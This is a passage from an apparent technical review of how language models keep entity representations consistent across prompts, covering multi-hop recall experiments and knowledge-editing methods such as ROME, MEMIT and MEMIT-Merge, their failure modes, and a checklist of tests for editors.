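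A vector can identify its entity long before the model can reuse the vector in other questions. While the model was still memorizing, converting the vector directly into token scores revealed the intermediate entity for 92% of chained facts. This is unsurprising, because the model learns to answer single facts at the same position. But when Ye and colleagues moved such a vector into a different two-step question, the model almost never applied the new question's second relation to it. Moving vectors this way began to work only once the model could combine facts in new ways.

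Ye and colleagues conclude that clustering is necessary for generalization but not sufficient. Their evidence that it isn't sufficient is that cohesion leveled off early while accuracy on new combinations of chained facts was still rising, both on three-step questions and in a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The case for necessity is weaker because it rests mostly on alignment and accuracy rising together.

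### Consistent vectors that later layers can't use

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, used nearly the same invented world but tested consistency by replacing the intermediate entity's vector in a two-step question with the same entity's vector from a different single fact. In the example, this would mean replacing the Paris vector from "France, capital" with the one from "Louvre, city" and checking whether the model still answers "Seine".

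Early in training, replacing the vector usually made the model answer incorrectly. As the model learned new combinations of chained facts, replacement vectors from chained facts began to preserve the correct answer. Those from isolated facts began to do so later, as the model learned to answer questions that start from an isolated fact. Replacing the vector with random noise lowered accuracy, so the model was using this position.

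Even so, consistent vectors did not help when the second fact was isolated. Zhang, Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to the different roles of the lower and upper layers. For a single fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only convert it into an output. In a two-step question, the upper layers have to look up the second fact, but they have never had to do this for isolated facts.

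Two measurements support this explanation. A linear map from the state after layer 5 predicts the final hidden state almost perfectly for single facts but much less accurately for two-step questions. Blocking the second relation from using information from the first in layers 6 to 8 reduces two-step accuracy to nearly zero, while the equivalent block hardly affects single facts.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues then trained the upper layers to look up isolated facts from hidden states, which substantially improved results on the failing cases. A looped model, in which the upper and lower halves share weights, also did much better than the standard model, which had stayed near chance. When only the second fact was isolated, looped models correctly answered 83% to 97% of questions about invented symbols and 74% to 79% of questions about real facts from Wikidata.

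### How far this applies to named entities

These experiments don't test whether an entity's vector changes with which fact a prompt asks for. The second relation comes after the position where both teams read the vector, so it can't affect the vector. The vectors differ because the prompts lead the model to the entity in different ways. For a named entity, the closest equivalent would be comparing "Paris" with "the capital of France", or two names for the same country.

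A named entity such as "France" also has the same starting vector in every prompt, while a model has to construct a vector for an unnamed Paris from other words. In the standard model of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, the vector for an inferred entity after layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero with the vector after layer 1 for the same entity when it was named. Some of this difference may come from comparing different layers, but it is a reason not to assume that inferred and named entities behave alike.

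The finding most likely to carry over is that a consistent vector is useful only if later layers have learned to use it. A model could represent France with the same vector in the capital and language prompts and still fail to name the capital.

### Facts stored at a person's name

In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) invented 100,000 people and wrote biographies that gave each person's birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and place of work. They trained small models from scratch on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

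With one biography per person, the models memorized the text almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions. Varying the biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies for each person | Questions answered correctly | Employer readable before any attribute appears |
|---|---|---|
| One, with sentences in a fixed order | 9.7% | about 2% |
| One, with sentences shuffled | 4.4% | 21.4% |
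| The same sentences in five random orders | 70% | 97.0% |
| Five wordings in a fixed order | 41% | 5.5% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% | 99.9% |

The last column comes from a position probe. Allen-Zhu and Li gave the trained model a biography and read its last-layer hidden state just before each of the six attributes. They used a linear classifier to predict all six attributes from each of these positions. They kept the model's weights fixed, apart from a small trainable adjustment to the embeddings. The column covers only the employer, while the accuracies average over all six attributes, so the two need not match.

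With a single fixed biography, the probe could barely predict the employer until the token just before it, where accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had apparently learned to predict the employer from the preceding details, such as the birth date and university, instead of from the name, which doesn't help when a question gives only the name. The model was most accurate on questions about the birth date, which always came right after the name, but it still answered only 33% of them correctly.

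The position probe can't test the name alone, because even its earliest position comes after a phrase such as "was born on". Allen-Zhu and Li therefore added a query probe, whose input is only the person's full name between a start token and an end token. A linear classifier predicts the six attributes from the last-layer hidden state at the end token. Across training sets, this probe's accuracy closely tracked accuracy on questions.

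This is good evidence that models answer better when a name alone is enough to retrieve a person's facts. The query probe doesn't measure stability, because it uses only one context for each name. The correlation is also across training sets rather than people, so it can't show whether the model answers best about the people with the most consistent vectors.

A model can get better at recalling facts about a person without any change to that person's biography. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and fine-tuned the model on questions about only these people. Accuracy on the original people, who still had one shuffled biography each, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. The probes also showed that the model now stored the original people's attributes more directly at their names. The model had apparently learned a general way of storing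 facts about people. Adding ordinary text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect.

### Training on biographies and questions together

Allen-Zhu and Li also found that mixing questions about half of the people into the original training raised accuracy on the other half to 86.6%, even with only one biography per person. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) examined hidden states to find out why this mixing helped.

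They fine-tuned existing models on biographies of 10,000 invented people. In two-stage training, the model learned all the biographies first and then questions about half of the people. In mixed training, it learned both together. The 2026 conference version of *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* gives these accuracies for Llama-3.2-3B on the people whose questions it had not seen:

| Attribute, in biography order | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
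|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| Average | 35.9% | 74.7% |

After two-stage training, accuracy fell sharply for attributes further from the name. Blood type was an exception, probably because there are only eight blood types to guess from.

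Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues compared the hidden state just before the attribute in the biography with the one just before the answer to the question. After mixed training, 76% of people had a similarity for the job attribute above the threshold that separated successful from failed recall, but only 20% did after two-stage training.

This association comes partly from how similarity was measured. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues computed it in a subspace they chose partly to make the two vectors differ little when recall succeeded and a lot when it failed. The vectors also come from a position where the model has already combined the person with the relation. The study varies the format of the text and not the relation, so it gives no direct evidence about how a person's vector changes from one relation to another.

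A second measure compares how often a linear probe can read the attribute from each kind of vector:

$$\text{failure ratio} = \frac{\text{accuracy from biographies} - \text{accuracy from questions}}{\text{accuracy from biographies}}$$

If the probe could read 80% of jobs from the biography vectors but only 20% from the question vectors, the ratio would be 0.75. The ratio was high after two-stage training and low after mixed training. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues call this causal evidence that inconsistent vectors make recall fail. But they did not replace the question vector with the biography vector and check the model's answer. A high ratio shows that the answer is missing from the question vector, which is close to restating that recall failed.

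In the conference version, when the biography contained only the person's name and the sentence about the job, the difference in probe accuracy between biographies and questions shrank to less than 10 points. The inconsistency therefore came much more from the long text before the attribute than from the question format. This agrees with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that a model trained on fixed biographies relies on the preceding details. In a related test, the name and job sentence alone preserved 82% of the probe's accuracy after mixed training, but only 48% after two-stage training.

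### Does consistency cause generalization?

Varied training data could produce consistent vectors and correct answers independently. Training on five retellings of a biography encourages the model to attach each fact to the name, and it also trains later layers to retrieve facts after different phrasings. Most of the experiments above can't separate these effects, because they changed the training data or its order and then observed both the vectors and the answers. For example, when Ye and colleagues lowered the share of chained facts from 80% to 50% or 30%, alignment and accuracy on questions starting from an isolated fact both stayed low.

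Some results are harder to explain by the data alone. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, alignment and accuracy on these questions rose and fell together during a single training run, although the training data stayed the same. Unstable training could have disturbed both, but we would expect such a close match if accuracy depended on alignment.

The comparison with looped models also changed only the architecture, not the data. The cosine similarity between the vectors for the inferred and the named entity rose from about zero to 0.81, and accuracy improved greatly. However, sharing weights also gives the upper layers direct access to everything the lower layers have learned about single facts, which could have improved accuracy even if the similarity of the vectors didn't matter.

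I think the most plausible explanation is that varied data makes the vectors consistent and that this helps, provided that training also teaches later layers to use them. A more decisive test would keep the data fixed and add a penalty during training:

$$\lambda \sum_{e}\sum_{r \ne r'} \|h_{e,r} - h_{e,r'}\|^2$$

where $h_{e,r}$ is the vector for entity $e$ in a relation-first prompt about relation $r$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. This would pull France's capital and language vectors together. The experimenter would also have to keep different countries apart, since the model could otherwise satisfy the penalty by giving them all the same vector. If accuracy on new questions rose more than under an equally strong penalty on random pairs of vectors, consistency would be part of the cause. The opposite experiment would train on varied data while pushing each entity's vectors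 apart. If accuracy stayed high anyway, consistency would be mostly a by-product.

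## Editing facts when one entity vector serves many relations

Knowledge editing changes specific facts in a model without retraining it. The most studied methods, called locate-then-edit, modify the weights of a few MLP layers using the key vector at the entity position. They rely on this key staying similar across prompts, but that stability also makes edits to different facts about the same entity interfere with each other.

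### Writing a fact into an MLP layer

ROME and its successor MEMIT treat the second matrix of an MLP layer, $W$, as a memory. Its input is the key $k$, and its output $Wk$ is the value, which the model adds to the entity's hidden state. If the columns of $K$ are the keys already in use and those of $V$ are their values, then $WK \approx V$. To change France's capital to Lyon, Meng and colleagues take three steps:

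1. They compute the key $k_*$ for "France", averaged over 50 random openings.
2. They use gradient descent to find a value $v_*$ that makes "Lyon" likely when it replaces the layer's output at "France". They also penalize changes in what the model predicts after "France is a", so that France remains a country.
3. They change $W$ so that it maps $k_*$ to $v_*$ while disturbing the outputs for other keys as little as possible:

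$$\hat W = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

$C$ describes how large keys usually are in each direction, as in the whitened similarity. Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ shows that the new output is exactly $v_*$.

The first step doesn't depend on the relation, so $v_*$ has to encode the whole fact, including that it concerns capitals. The model adds $v_*$ to the France vector whenever the key is close to $k_*$, whatever the question. The edit stays confined to capitals only if later layers ignore the new information when the question is about something else.

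MEMIT, introduced in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). It may be impossible to satisfy every request exactly, so MEMIT minimizes the total squared error. The change to each matrix is

$$\Delta = R K_*^\top (C_0 + K_* K_*^\top)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K_*$ are the keys of the new facts, those of $R$ are the requested changes in the layer's output, and $C_0$ is a scaled-up $C$ that protects existing memories. After 10,000 edits, GPT-J answered 96.7% of the edited questions correctly, compared with 26.4% before editing. Applying ROME 10,000 times in a row left it at 21.0%.

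### Many facts, one key

MEMIT's rules exclude contradictory requests, such as making Michael Jordan play both baseball and soccer, but allow edits to different relations of one entity. *MEMIT-Merge* (Dong, Shen and Xia, 2025) shows that these edits also conflict. "John Smith now plays basketball" and "John Smith comes from England" both start with the name, so the causal mask gives them the same key, but MEMIT computes a different value for each.

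The formula for $\Delta$ shows the result. Suppose $n$ edits share the key $k$ and request the changes $r_1, \dots, r_n$. With $q = k^\top C_0^{-1} k$, the layer's output at $k$ changes by

$$\Delta k = \frac{nq}{1+nq} \cdot \frac{r_1 + \dots + r_n}{n}$$

which is at most the average of the requests. For example, suppose the first number of the output encodes John Smith's sport and the second his country, and a change of 3 is enough to alter an answer. The sport edit requests (4, 0) and the country edit (0, 4). Their average is (2, 2), so both edits fail. The change (4, 4) would make both succeed, but MEMIT doesn't find it, because it treats the 0 in each request as just as binding as the 4.

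MEMIT-Merge instead searches for one value that works for all the new facts about an entity:

$$v = \arg\min_v \sum_j -\log P_v(o_j \mid s, r_j)$$

Here $s$ is the entity, $r_j$ is a relation and $o_j$ is its new answer. To test this, Dong and colleagues took 100 facts with different relations and assigned them either to 100 different people or all to John Smith. When they made all 100 edits at once, the success rates were:

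| Model | Different people, MEMIT | John Smith, MEMIT | John Smith, merged values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.00 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.99 | 0.31 | 0.67 |
| GPT-J | 1.00 | 0.27 | 0.51 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.71 |

Fine-tuning a single layer, which doesn't use keys, was affected much less than MEMIT by whether the facts were about the same person. In Llama-3-8B, it succeeded 73% of the time when the facts were about different people and 67% when they were all about John Smith. This supports the explanation that shared keys cause MEMIT's failures.

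With smaller batches, merging kept the success rate above 90% where MEMIT's had fallen to about 50%. With 100 edits, some still fail, which may be because one value can't hold so many facts or because the search for that value stopped before reaching the best solution. The first explanation would fit Ravfogel and colleagues' result that an entity vector needs more room as the number of relations grows.

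The conflict is less severe in relation-first prompts, where the keys can differ. Dong and colleagues measured the average distance between keys in Qwen2.5-1.5B:

| Prompt | John Smith, different relations | Different people and relations |
|---|---|---|
| {person}'s {relation} is | 0.0 | 25.8 |
| The name of the {relation} of {person} is | 10.5 | 26.2 |

This is one of the few measurements in which the relation varies before a fixed name. Changing only the relation moved John Smith's key about 40% as far as changing both the person and the relation. Park and colleagues found a similar figure, 38%, for changing a neutral prefix relative to changing the entity, so there is no sign that relation words have an unusually large effect on the key. However, the two results come from different models, and the relation result comes from a single name. The relation phrases also differ in length, which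 shifts the name's position, and the measurement included no paraphrases to show how far rewording alone moves the key.

Dong and colleagues tested sets of keys with average distances of about 0, 10 and 25, and found that edits succeeded more often when the keys were further apart. We therefore expect relation-first edits about one person to interfere with each other less than entity-first edits, but more than edits about different people.

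In the same study, Dong and colleagues made the edits with sentences that put the entity first, then tested them on paraphrases that put the relation first. When the edits were about different people, MEMIT's edits succeeded on 77% to 91% of the paraphrases, depending on the model. Most edits evidently still worked when the relation came before the name, even though the keys were no longer identical.

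Making the edits one at a time doesn't avoid the conflict. ROME forces the output at $k$ to equal the newest value exactly, so an earlier edit survives only if the search for the new value happened to preserve it. Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* with S²RKE, a collection of about 22,000 facts on 4,503 entities. The first edit in a sequence succeeded much less often if the last one concerned the same entity. In a separate test with MEMIT on GPT-J, the keys of two edits about one entity had cosine similarities near 1, and the first edit again did worse than when the edits concerned different entities.

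### When the key changes completely

In 2024, two teams found out why a single ROME edit could sometimes ruin a model. Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, and Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, both traced the problem to ROME's code. In some places the code used the key $\bar k$, averaged over random prefixes, and in others the key $k_u$ from the prompt without a prefix:

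$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_u)(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top}{(C^{-1}\bar k)^\top k_u}$$

This does little harm when the two keys are similar. When they are very different, the denominator can be close to zero, which makes the update enormous. In GPT-2 XL, Yang and colleagues found an average denominator of 9.60 for normal edits and 0.04 for those that ruined the model. The numerator was also about twice as large for the harmful edits, so their typical update was roughly 500 times as large as a normal one. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, rose from 69 to as much as 26,000.

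In nearly all the bad cases in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, the entity's name was a single token at the start of the prompt. The first token can attend only to itself, and in these models its vector becomes almost the same whatever the word is. At the edited layer of GPT-2 XL, the keys of first tokens were on average 0.58 away from their common center, compared with 13.9 for later tokens. So when "France" starts the prompt, its key is more like the keys of other first words than like the key "France" has later in a sentence.

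The cause of this anomaly isn't fully known. Giving the first token the position vector of the second made the damage much smaller in GPT-2 XL but not in GPT-J. First tokens looked normal in the encoder of T5-3B, where every token can attend to all the others, so the causal mask may be part of the cause.

Using the averaged key throughout the formula prevents the collapse. But Yang and colleagues found that the edits then succeeded in only 5% of the cases that had previously caused collapse in GPT-2 XL, because the test prompts still started with the name and produced the abnormal key. Adding a random opening to the test prompts raised success to 100%, although the edits worked on only 17% of paraphrases.

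Llama-2, Mistral and Llama-3 avoid the problem because their tokenizers add a beginning-of-text token, so the entity's name is never first. When Yang and colleagues removed this token, ROME ruined these models too. Even with the token, Llama-2 collapsed on 21 of the 21,919 facts in CounterFact. The entity names in those cases end with a period, but the reason for the collapse is unknown.

Gupta and colleagues compared two repairs, one that uses the averaged key everywhere and one that uses the unprefixed key everywhere. After 5,000 successive edits to GPT-J, the new answer was more probable than the old one for 98% of the facts with averaged keys and nearly 100% with unprefixed keys, compared with 62% for the original code. Using either key consistently is therefore enough to prevent the collapse. Averaging also helps edits carry over to paraphrases. In single edits to GPT-2 XL, 96% carried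 over with averaged keys and 89% with unprefixed ones.

### Edits lost in rephrasing and long texts

Most changes in a key are much smaller than the first-token anomaly, but they can still make an edit fail. Yan and colleagues, who measured how far keys move under various disturbances, also tested whether edits to LLaMA-2-7B survive them. To improve the results, they added an adapter, a small trained network that adjusts the key:

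$$\hat k = k + g(k)\,p(k)$$

The function $p$ moves the key toward the one used for the edit, and the gate $g$ determines whether to apply the adjustment to a given token. Training increases the whitened similarity between the edit's key and the keys from other names and contexts for the same entity. A second term in the training objective keeps the edit's own key where it is. On disturbances that did not appear in the adapter's training, the success rates were:

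| Test | ROME | ROME with adapter | MEMIT | MEMIT with adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another name for the entity | 62.6% | 75.5% | 73.4% | 84.4% |
| Long unrelated text added | 89.8% | 91.3% | 94.3% | 94.2% |
| Tokens of the name shuffled | 13.7% | 28.7% | 32.0% | 45.2% |

All four methods succeeded at least 99% of the time on the original prompts. The adapter helped more with alternative names it had seen in training, raising ROME's success rate on them from 61% to 88%. With the adapter, ROME left 94.6% of facts about other entities intact, down from 96.1%. Yan and colleagues tested only one edit at a time.

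Long unrelated text moves the keys considerably, but about 90% of ROME's edits still worked, so an edit can evidently often succeed when only part of it takes effect. The failures on shuffled names matter less, because a user wouldn't type a name such as "ia Sloven".

The adapter makes an entity's keys more alike, so it can't resolve conflicts between edits to different relations. In relation-first prompts, it could worsen these conflicts by removing differences between the keys.

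Merged edits are especially sensitive to changes in the key. Liu, Si and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Covariance Trap*, found that models edited with MEMIT-Merge often failed to produce the new facts when the question came as an instruction. To find out why, they made two measurements in Qwen2.5-7B:

- They added random noise to the value and recorded how much it could tolerate before the new answer became unreliable. The average limit was 92.9 for single facts but only 23.3 for merged ones, probably because a merged value has to satisfy several relations at once.
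- They measured how much the edit's contribution to the layer's output changed when a question or an instruction replaced the original statement. The average change was 26.1, slightly more than a merged value could tolerate.

The keys had cosines of 0.88 to 0.92 across these formats, but whitening by $C^{-1}$ magnified their small differences. Replacing $C$ with the identity matrix, which treats all directions alike, reduced the change to 17.4.

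Liu, Si and colleagues' method, RoSE, makes this replacement and also optimizes the value on several phrasings of each fact. It raised success on instructions from 75.5% to 86.7% in Qwen2.5-7B and from 75.1% to 87.3% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the share of unrelated facts left intact fell by only about half a percentage point. However, all the edits to an entity must be made together.

Their explanation is plausible but less certain than they suggest. The limit of 23.3 was measured with random noise, but a change of format moves the output in particular directions, so a shift of 26.1 could be harmless or much worse than noise of the same size. They also justify dropping $C$ by the low cosine similarity between keys of different entities (0.04 in their data). Other studies have found considerable overlap between such keys, so the replacement may be riskier in other models.

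Masked diffusion models have less stable keys. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026) show in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* that the first attention layer of LLaDA-8B brings the relation's wording into the entity's vector. When they allowed the entity's tokens to attend only to the relation's words, 84% of that layer's causal effect remained. An edit based on one sentence therefore carries over poorly to paraphrases.

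Guo and colleagues address this by computing keys from many versions of the sentence, some with part of the relation masked, and searching for one value that works in all of them. Their edits succeeded at least 97.6% of the time on the original prompts and carried over to paraphrases more often than edits made without the masked versions. ROME similarly averages over the text around a fact, but this method also averages over the wording of the relation.

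### Spillover to the entity's other facts

Even a single edit can change answers about other relations. *Relation Also Knows* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which ROME edits GPT-2 XL to complete "Lionel Messi is a native speaker of" with "Chinese". The edited model then completed "Lionel Messi plays for the club called" with "Shanghai Shenhua" instead of "FC Barcelona".

They attribute the problem to the position of the edit. In these prompts, the key at "Messi" is the same for both questions, so the new value enters the hidden state in both cases. Their remedy, RETS, edits a later layer at the last token of the relation, by which point the model has processed both the entity and the relation. An additional constraint keeps the layer's output the same for prompts about other entities.

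In GPT-2 XL, the two methods compare as follows:

| Measure | ROME | RETS | RETS without the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| The edit succeeds | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| It carries over to paraphrases | 96.4% | 71.5% | 67.2% |
| Other relations of the same entity survive | 41.1% | 78.5% | 86.9% |
| The same relation of other entities survives | 76.0% | 68.6% | 35.1% |
| Fluency score | 622.6 | 577.4 | 626.1 |

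RETS nearly doubles the share of the entity's other facts that survive, but it does worse on paraphrases, other entities and fluency. The pattern is the same in GPT-J. The similarity between keys at the new position helps to explain these declines. The average cosine was 0.54 between prompts with the same relation and different entities, but only 0.39 between paraphrases of the same fact. The new key therefore distinguishes relations well but entities poorly, the reverse of the key it replaced.

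The score for other relations may also understate the spillover, because it counts a fact as intact if the original answer remains more probable than the inserted one. In the Messi example, the score compares "FC Barcelona" with "Chinese", so the fact about his club could count as intact even though the model now names a club in Shanghai.

Liu, Liu and colleagues support their choice of position with a version of causal tracing that adds noise to the relation. Restoring the last relation token had by far the largest effect. But that token was also the last in the prompt, where the model makes its prediction, so the result doesn't show that the position has a special role in processing relations.

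Spillover may also come from the way editors compute the value. *Causal Path Alignment* (2025) attributes it to a "subject-dominant shortcut" in the optimization, which selects a value that makes the new answer likely, on the assumption that this is enough for a robust edit. Both a vector that changes only Messi's native language and one that promotes "Chinese" after any mention of him would meet this criterion. ROME's penalty uses a single neutral prompt, "Lionel Messi is a", and doesn't directly protect his club or birthplace. If this explanation is right, an editor could still edit at the entity position but add some of the entity's other facts to the objective, much as MEMIT-Merge adds several new ones.

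Edits can also spill over to other entities through the part of the key that most entities share. Besides removing this part, SUIT, the method of Park and colleagues, restricts the change in the hidden state to two learned directions, one intended to promote the new answer and the other to suppress the old one. They edited 1,000 CounterFact facts in LLaMA3-8B, 100 at a time, and compared SUIT with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, a variant designed to protect existing knowledge:

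| Method | Edits succeed | Paraphrases succeed | Facts about other entities survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 76.2% | 74.0% | 28.2% |
| AlphaEdit | 97.3% | 88.7% | 31.0% |
| SUIT | 99.7% | 90.3% | 74.2% |

When Park and colleagues made the 1,000 edits one at a time, SUIT still left 71.9% of the facts about other entities intact, while AlphaEdit left 16.5% and MEMIT none. On prompts about other entities, 68% of the squared size of MEMIT's effect came through the shared part of the key, compared with 2% for SUIT. But removing that part doesn't help separate an entity's relations, which still share one key in entity-first prompts.

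### Checks for an editor

Success on the edited sentence reveals few of these problems. An editor should also check the following:

| Check | Problem it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Before editing, compare the edit's key with keys from realistic prompts, including both orders, instructions and long texts | The edit will not take effect in other prompts |
| Compare the update's denominator and overall size with those of normal edits | The edit may ruin the model |
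| Confirm that the beginning-of-text token is present both when editing and when testing | The name has an abnormal first-token key |
| Group the planned edits by entity | Several edits share a key and need one merged value |
| Ask about earlier edits again after each later one | Later edits have overwritten earlier ones |
| Ask about the entity's other relations | The edit has spilled over within the entity |
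| Ask the same question about similar entities | The edit has spilled over to other entities |
| Measure perplexity on ordinary text | The model has become worse in general |

The model should write out its answers to the questions about other relations, because comparing the probabilities of the old and new answers can miss changes like the one to Messi's club.

When one fact is edited, some other facts should change with it. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes tests for this from the RippleEdits benchmark, using an edit that changes the musician Prince's sibling. The edited model should name the new sibling when asked for the sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" or of "the founder of Paisley Park Records". When asked for the profession of Prince's sibling, it should give the new sibling's profession. Unrelated facts about Prince should stay the same.

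High scores for preserving other facts are informative only if the edits also succeed. In the John Smith experiment, MEMIT left 98% to 100% of the unrelated facts intact, but Dong and colleagues attribute this to most of its edits failing, which left the model almost unchanged.
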